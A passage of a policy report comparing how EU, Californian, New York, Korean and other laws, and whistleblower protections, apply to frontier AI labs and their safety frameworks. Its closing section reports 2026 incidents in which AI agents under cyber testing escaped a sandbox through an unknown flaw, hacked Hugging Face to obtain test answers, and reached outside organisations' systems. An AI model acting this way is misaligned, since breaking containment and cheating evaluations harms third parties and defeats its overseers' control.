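A lab can also gather views by recruiting people online. In an early attempt in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 adults, all in the US, to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The team then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed lower bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on its tasks (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues,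 *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

That was a research model, but the exercise also had a small effect on a product. Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, that it had added a principle about respect for disability rights that came from this research.

OpenAI's attempt was more international. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy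 theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one accepted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, party or politician, as long as it does not exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. OpenAI rejected a popular proposal to allow more political content tailored to individuals because it feared such targeting on a large scale. Many participants also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off until it had better safeguards.

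These are real changes to rules, and OpenAI was fairly open about what it had turned down. But the survey had serious limits as a way of finding unfamiliar risks. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences shared across the whole group, so it would probably have left out a worry that only the Kenyan participants had. It did not ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they meant. Neither lab asked the public about the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

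### What an office adds

An employee abroad can raise a subject that nobody at headquarters thought to ask about, answer questions about it, and complain again if the fix doesn't work. Offices abroad also hear from people who use the models all day. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office, it said thousands of engineers at Naver, a Korean internet company, were using its coding tool. If a safeguard behaves oddly in Korean, some of those engineers will probably notice before anyone in San Francisco.

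But the office hears mainly from its customers, who are not representative of the country. Its head has spent three decades leading technology businesses. Anthropic did not mention a role for the office in safety decisions when it announced the opening.

Research offices have a more direct route to safety decisions, because the people who design evaluations do not need a sales department to pass on their concerns. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that the London researchers' responsibilities will include evaluation and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. OpenAI has also advertised a London job for a data scientist working on safety. But these researchers work in English, and many have the same training as their colleagues in California, so the foreign staff with the most influence over safety may add the least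 to what headquarters already knows.

In their announcements about offices abroad, OpenAI and Anthropic have given no example of a threshold, safeguard or release decision that changed because of information from a foreign office. When Anthropic (2026) signed an agreement with Australia, it said that sharing information with safety institutes in the US, UK and Japan had helped developers make their models safer, but it did not say what had changed. The nearest documented cases involve a foreign government. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described safeguards they had strengthened after the UK AI Security Institute found ways around them. Labs rarely publish their internal arguments, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that offices have no effect, though a lab could prove the diversity claim with one good case.

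### Protection for employees who report problems

Managers are less likely to pass on a report that embarrasses them, and the person who makes it may lose their job. That person's protection depends on where they work and what they do.

The EU's Whistleblower Protection Directive of 2019 covers people who learn through their work that someone has broken EU law in certain fields. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. A company with 50 or more workers must set up a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In the European Commission's view, a large subsidiary needs its own channel and can't rely only on its parent company's. Workers may also go directly to a public authority. An employer that punishes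 someone after they report must prove that it had a legitimate reason.

From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Before that date, they had to show that the breach also fell within a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a bad enough breach of a lab's safety framework may also break the Act, even though the framework is not itself EU law.

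In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for people who work for or with those providers. They can use it anonymously to report a suspected breach in any official EU language, follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions. An employee in Dublin or Milan can therefore report a concern without going through the country manager or headquarters.

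California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a narrower group of "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. A salesperson who discovers that customers are evading a safeguard is probably not covered. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report that a company has broken the law, but a dangerous practice may be legal.

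Reports tend to get lost before they reach people with authority, and SB 53 addresses this. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on what the company is doing about their report. At least once a quarter, developers must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors. A concern raised through this channel should therefore reach the company's leaders even if a middle manager wants to hold it back.

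British law covers more kinds of worker than SB 53 and more kinds of wrongdoing than the EU directive. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. This protection applies wherever the wrongdoing happens, and whether British or foreign law forbids it. The main gap is that most private employers have no general duty to investigate what a whistleblower tells them.

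### A researcher in London

Suppose a safety researcher works in London for the British subsidiary of a large American lab. The lab has promised in its published framework to finish certain cybersecurity tests before releasing a model. She learns that the parent company released a model before finishing those tests and told the public it had followed the framework.

An employee in Britain who believes her lab has broken its safety framework has to decide whether this is a legal wrong or only a broken promise. British law does not require the lab to follow its framework, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about their compliance. Because British law recognises breaches of foreign law, she can rely on the Californian duty in a British employment tribunal. She only has to prove that she reasonably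 believed the parent company had breached it.

The subsidiary employs her, so telling her manager in London is the simplest protected step, but the manager has no power over the release. British law also protects her if she tells the parent company, because she reasonably believes that the failure is mainly the parent's. She would be wise to tell both in writing, with specific facts. If she later needs to go outside the company, having already told her employer is one way to qualify for protection.

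A British employee has weaker protection if she reports a concern outside the company. She can report to certain official bodies on fairly easy terms, but the UK has no general AI regulator, and in 2025 the AI Security Institute was not on the government's list of these bodies. If she gives the institute her evidence, the law would probably treat that much like a disclosure to a newspaper. To be protected, she would have to believe the information was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and show that going outside the company was reasonable in the circumstances. She would also have to meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer or reasonably fearing punishment if she did. She can speak to a lawyer without meeting any of these tests.

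If the lab offers the model in the EU, she could use the AI Office's tool, and the Office can investigate the lab. But the EU directive takes effect through the national laws of member states, which no longer include the UK. If her British employer dismissed her, she would probably have to rely on the stricter British rules for outside disclosures.

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 and may be the official best placed to act on a report from an employee of a developer's British subsidiary. No court has settled whether SB 53 protects such an employee. Her work is the kind the law was meant to cover, but she is employed by the subsidiary rather than the developer itself, and Californian courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply to events elsewhere. She might give the attorney general the evidence the law was meant to bring out and still have to rely on British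 law alone to defend her job.

If the subsidiary dismisses her for a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, no matter how briefly she has worked there. A confidentiality clause in her contract cannot prevent such a disclosure. The tribunal can award uncapped compensation, but it cannot order the American parent to withdraw the model or finish the tests.

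## When a country's law applies to a foreign lab

A country's law can apply to a lab that has no employees there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority questioned the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority still ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

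Legislators can apply a law to a foreign lab because it offers a model on the local market, affects people there, develops the model there, or does business through a local establishment, such as an office or subsidiary. Laws on frontier AI usually add a test of size, based on the company's revenue, its number of users, or the amount of computation used in training. A minimum amount of computation is called a compute threshold and is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

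### The EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and the labs' main models fit this description. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A lab in San Francisco therefore comes under the Act when it first lets customers in Lisbon use a new model. Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI systems, such as finished products built on a model, if people use the system's output in the EU.

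Developing a model in the EU does not by itself trigger the EU AI Act, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab's Paris office could help train a model for years without the Act applying.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities. It is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

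Under the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documents and met its obligations, keeps the documents for ten years, and answers the AI Office on the provider's behalf. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

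These rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Foreign subsidiaries' revenue counts, so a lab can't get under that limit by booking its sales through them.

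SB 53 has no clause limiting its duties to developers with users, offices or data centres in California. A developer with no business in the state would have good grounds to object to being covered, and no court has settled how far the law extends. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly make that objection, because they are based in San Francisco. Their frameworks have to cover their frontier models wherever the customers are, so the law also gives some protection to people abroad, including in Seoul.

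New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The original also required that computing for the model cost more than $100 million. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

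SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal action does not appear to have overridden either law. On 11 December 2025 the White House issued an executive order in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the order called on the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

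New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the state has continued to implement it. In November 2026 it opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must register by 1 January, according to ZDNet Korea's *중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고* (김, 2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, is due to take effect early in 2027.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

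Korea's act has the broadest rule of the four on foreign conduct. Article 4 applies it to anything done abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The lawyer Lee Su-kyung explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026) that a company with no server or office in Korea is still subject to the act if it offers a service in Korean or earns money from Korean users.

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses different size tests for different duties. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the criteria for the duties on the most advanced systems include training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

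The duty to appoint a local representative, in Article 36, depends on the company. It applies to an AI business with no address or office in Korea that meets any one of four conditions in Article 29 of the act's enforcement decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year;
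- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying the science ministry's order to stop or correct a breach.

The act and its decree have been in force since 22 January 2026. The ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life.

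### One model under four laws

Suppose a lab with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it worldwide in December 2026. The lab also sells a larger model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In the EU, the smaller model is at five times the threshold, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. In California, the same model is at half the threshold, so it is not a frontier model. The same will be true in New York when its law takes effect. In Korea, the model also falls short of the 10²⁶ criterion for advanced systems, but the lab must still tell users that they are dealing with AI. It may also need a representative because of its revenue.

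The lab's larger model makes little difference to this. The lab counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53 because of the 2 × 10²⁶ model, but the duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents cover only frontier models. If the lab had never trained anything above 10²⁶ and did not plan to, SB 53 would not apply to it, whatever its revenue. The EU and Korean compute tests also apply to the individual model or system, not the developer's largest one.

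SB 53's whistleblower rules are an exception, because they cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including small ones. The law could therefore protect an employee who reports a danger that it did not require the lab to look for.

The answer can also depend on how the lab built the smaller model. If it took an existing model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, California would count both, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold.

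| Law | Link to the territory | Compute threshold for each model or system | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | In force for new general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | None stated | 10²⁶ operations | Group revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
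| Korea AI Basic Act | Effect on the Korean market or users | 10²⁶ FLOP, with other criteria | Revenue, users or a past fine, for the representative only | In force, fines mostly deferred |

Many real models, like the smaller one, fall below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning, so California's way of counting would not put these models over the threshold. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it.

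The American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, which leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, even though California's legislature meant to cover the most advanced models. Anthropic supported SB 53 but has since asked for a lower threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He also said the higher threshold was the only reason the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would match the European threshold. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

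California may revise its compute threshold, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Any new threshold will also become outdated if training keeps getting more efficient, and outsiders will find it hard to check which models exceed it, because labs usually keep their compute figures secret. The EU's rule has the same weaknesses, but the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

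### Japan, the UK and India

Several countries where labs have offices have no comparable law. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate and give advice, but the act has no compute threshold and no fines. The UK leaves AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and online safety. *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* (진, 2026) reports that the government ruled out a separate AI law in December 2026, amid concern that one would only block the country's access to the most advanced models. India published voluntary governance guidelines in November 2025 and otherwise relies on its laws on information technology and personal data. A lab that opens in Tokyo, London or Bengaluru still has to obey ordinary law, but it has no special duties about catastrophic risk. This may change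 in Australia, where *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports plans for compulsory risk assessments and incident reports.

### What an office or subsidiary adds

Serving users in a country is often enough to bring a lab under its law, so opening an office there mostly changes what the government can do if the lab breaks that law. Fines can achieve little against a company with no local office, as the case of Clearview AI shows. Clearview, an American facial recognition company, had no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

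American courts offer foreign regulators little help in collecting fines. California's statute for enforcing foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. A regulator that wants to collect from a San Francisco lab therefore needs the lab to have assets in the regulator's own country, such as a bank account or money owed by customers there.

Brazil used this kind of leverage against the social network X in 2024. X closed its Brazilian office after a dispute with a Supreme Court judge over orders to block accounts. The judge then demanded that X name a legal representative, and blocked the service in Brazil when it refused. He also froze the local accounts of Starlink, a separate company that Elon Musk also controls, and the court took money from both companies to pay X's fines. X appointed a representative, and the service returned in October. A country's courts can use all of these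 means of pressure against a lab as soon as it has a subsidiary, staff and customers there.

A local subsidiary lets a regulator enforce a lab's safety duties, but it would also let the government press the lab to hand over user data or loosen a safeguard.

### Anthropic's representative in Korea

Korea's representative rule is meant to give the government a contact even where it has no such leverage. The representative has three tasks: to submit the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, to ask the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and to help with the safety measures for high-impact systems, including checking that the documents are current and accurate. High-impact systems are those used in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and loans. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the act treats the breach as the lab's own.

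Anthropic was the first foreign AI company to register one. Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, found that the company had named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, and made a legal executive at headquarters the responsible person. Anthropic also published the contact details in its privacy policy. It did all this before opening its Seoul office on 17 June 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*).

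The act may not have required Anthropic to appoint a representative. Article 36 covers companies without an address or office in Korea, and Anthropic had a Korean company. But if an office were enough to avoid the duty, a lab could open a small sales office in Seoul and leave the ministry with nobody who could speak for headquarters. The ministry reads the rule differently. In *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), an official says the duty depends on who actually runs the service. If the foreign headquarters runs it, the lab may need a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary.

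Anthropic's arrangement suits that purpose fairly well. The subsidiary can receive official letters in Seoul, and the executive is presumably closer than any country manager to the people who decide on tests and releases. But the executive works for the American parent, and the appointment gives the subsidiary no new say in decisions about models.

By August 2026, Anthropic was still the only lab to have completed registration. Google had applied and was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished registering. The ministry planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delays.

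OpenAI had responded to a similar rule in Korea's privacy law. Since October 2025, that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint the subsidiary as its local representative. The privacy regulator had told 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to stop using law firms or other outside companies for the job. OpenAI updated its privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline.

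Under the AI Basic Act, a company that fails to appoint a representative faces a flat fine of 20 million won, roughly $15,000, which the ministry is not yet collecting. A ministry official told Son that companies worry more about what a representative's authority would mean for their contracts and under international law. Some may also be waiting for parliament to act on a bill, introduced in May, that would favor Korean subsidiaries as representatives and require a named contact who is always reachable. These explanations are plausible, but Anthropic registered despite facing the same uncertainties.

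OpenAI and Google will need a representative under a third law. From 21 January 2027, Korea's consumer protection rules for online commerce will require large foreign platforms to appoint one. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, names both companies among those affected. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces these rules, has said it will immediately investigate companies that do not comply.

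### OpenAI, Italy and Ireland

Opening a subsidiary in the EU can change which regulator a lab answers to. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals mostly with that state's data protection authority, which leads cases for the whole EU. A company with no establishment in the EU has to deal with each national authority separately. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no lead authority because it had only a representative in Europe, not an establishment.

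Italy's authority therefore acted alone. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data on such a scale, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check for Italian users, clearer information, and a form for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training. The authority continued its investigation.

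On 15 February 2024 OpenAI Ireland Limited became the company responsible for European users' data, and the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. Two days earlier, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had published its view of what counts as a company's main establishment, which determines its lead authority. In the Board's view, a head office in the EU qualifies only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions, so a nominal office in Dublin would not have been enough. Data protection law therefore gives a lab a reason to move some real authority abroad, though OpenAI Ireland's board has no such authority over safety.

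Italy kept its case about what OpenAI had done before the move to Ireland in February 2024, and referred any breaches that might have continued after that to Ireland. In December 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

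Italy's data protection authority got its quickest results from OpenAI in April 2023, when the company had no office in the EU and the authority had not fined it. The company acted because it had lost access to Italian users. The authority could still order an urgent stop today, but normally for no more than three months and only in Italy. For a longer investigation, it would depend on the Irish authority, though it can object to a draft Irish decision and take the dispute to the European Data Protection Board.

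OpenAI could not choose its AI safety regulator in the same way, because a lab in Dublin answers to the same AI Office as one in Milan. But because OpenAI Ireland is a provider established in the EU, the AI Act does not require it to appoint an authorised representative. Nobody therefore has the representative's duty to resign and report the lab if it breaks the rules.

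## What different laws require of the same safety policy

A lab that sells its best models in Europe, California, New York and South Korea has to satisfy four laws with one safety framework. The laws overlap a good deal, partly because legislators borrowed from labs' existing practices. Both American laws open with findings that the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough.

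Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents. The Act itself does not require a safety policy, but the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns these duties into detailed commitments, including a written framework. A lab that has not signed the Code must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

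The table compares the duties for the most capable models. The American columns follow California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE Act in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | EU AI Act with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Yes, and the lab must follow it | Yes, "in detail", and the lab must follow it | Risk management throughout the system's life, but no set document |
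| Publication or filing | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Public, with redactions allowed | Public, with redactions allowed | Results of safety measures to the science ministry |
| Model reports | Full report to the AI Office, normally by release | Public report by release | Public report by release | None beyond the results sent to the ministry |
| Outside evaluation | Independent testers, with exceptions | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part | Not required |
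| Cybersecurity | Protection of the model against defined threats | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | Framework must cover security of unreleased weights | No specific rule on weights |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Duty to monitor and respond; no reporting deadline in the act |
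| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

In practice, the laws differ most in who can read the documents. Under California and New York law, a lab must publish its framework but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided it describes what it removed and why. The EU's AI Office gets the complete text, so its officials can read passages that nobody in California outside the company has seen, while the European public may get only a summary. India and Japan have no comparable law, but people there can read whatever the American laws have made the lab publish.

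Both American laws also cover models that a lab uses only internally. Every three months, or on another schedule it arranges, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The public cannot see these summaries.

Only the Code requires outsiders to test a model, and it makes exceptions, for example when a lab has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. An earlier version of the Californian bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. New York's final law also dropped outside audits, as MultiState notes. A lab can apparently satisfy the remaining disclosure rule by reporting that no outsider took part.

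The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% or €15 million, for refusing to give information or giving a misleading answer as for breaching the main safety duties. Some secondary sources instead give 1%, a figure from Article 99, which covers false answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

For a lab with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission would have to justify any such fine by the gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice could reduce it. The Korean ministry can fine a lab over its safety measures only after the lab has disobeyed an order to stop or correct a breach. In serious cases, the EU's AI Office can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

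### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test each new frontier model, in English and Korean, for its ability to help with biological weapons. The lab then releases a model without the Korean test. A few years ago, the lab would have faced criticism and perhaps a complaint that it had misled its customers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping a test that the framework requires is now a violation even if no one is harmed, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework, that statement may be a second violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. From January, the same conduct will also break New York law if that law covers the model.

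The EU AI Act does not list a lab's breach of its own framework as an offence, but a lab that signed the Code has committed itself to implementing its framework, and the AI Office could treat the missing test as evidence that the lab had not evaluated the model properly. In Korea, the ministry would have to find that the lab had failed to manage risks as the AI Basic Act requires, because the act gives a lab's own framework no special status. In Japan or India, the breach would have no effect under any AI law.

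California's attorney general could therefore penalise the lab under SB 53 for skipping a test meant to protect people in Seoul, while the Korean ministry might have no grounds to act. The people in Seoul could not sue under SB 53 themselves, because only the attorney general can recover the penalty.

An early dispute suggests that the duty may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it complied and called the relevant wording in its own *Preparedness Framework* ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A company has an advantage in such a dispute when it wrote the rule and can later explain what it meant.

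### What the published frameworks commit labs to

The American laws enforce whatever a lab has promised, so they are only as strict as the promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI measured twelve companies' frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

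Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without solving new technical problems. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

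The study found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody has identified yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing drastic steps such as pausing development.

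These scores don't measure legal compliance. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, so a lab with a poor score may be careful in practice. It also mostly checked whether a commitment was there, not how good it was. The benchmark was demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and several labs have rewritten their frameworks since the study.

The study is still relevant to compliance, because a lab that scored 18% could fully satisfy SB 53. The law requires the framework to describe the lab's approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and incidents, but sets no minimum standard for any. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a lab broke a promise to "consider" pausing. SaferAI's researchers note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a lab violating its own framework.

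A lab that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. Anthropic's framework, the most detailed by this measure, probably gives the attorney general the most to enforce. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by prescribing much of what a framework must contain, including measurable risk tiers and safety margins, so the AI Office can object to a framework that is too vague. New York may also set minimum standards for frameworks. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) records a bill that would assign this task to a state office, but the bill was still in committee at its last recorded action, in May.

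### Headquarters rewrites its framework

A hypothetical lab in San Francisco has promised to pause development when safeguards fail. On Monday, 1 March 2027, it replaces that promise with a promise to consider pausing. The lab has signed the Code of Practice, and all four laws cover its models.

- By 8 March, five business days later, the lab must give the AI Office the new framework without redactions. It must also keep a log of how and why it changed the text.
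- By 31 March it must publish the new framework and a justification, under both American laws.
- In Korea it has no separate duty to announce the change, though what it tells the ministry about its safety measures would have to be accurate under the new policy.
- In countries without such a law, it need not tell anyone. Officials there can read the new version online.

The lab needs nobody's permission to weaken its promise, and it can probably write one explanation for everyone. The AI Office is best placed to object to the substance of the change, but it would have to argue that the weaker promise leaves the lab in breach of Article 55. California and New York require a justification but set no standard for judging it.

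The American 30-day rule also does not require a lab to publish a change before acting on it. The imaginary lab could apparently adopt its new rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March, and explain the change three weeks later. It would have to publish a report on the model at release, including the steps it took to fulfil its framework, so an attentive reader might notice the change. The 30-day rule applies only to "material" modifications. Neither law defines "material", so the lab makes the first judgment about whether it has to explain a change at all.

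Even so, the rule improves on what came before. SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a log of changes. A new version also presumably does not excuse a breach of the old one, so if the lab had ignored its promise to pause in February, the attorney general could still sue over that in April.

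### The incidents of July 2026

The timing of the laws differs most for incident reporting. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. A year later, two American labs disclosed incidents that tested the newer rules.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet.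 The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and covered more than 141,000 transcripts. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations. According to the company's explanation in Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open. Two of the organisations did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said it had found no evidence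 of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

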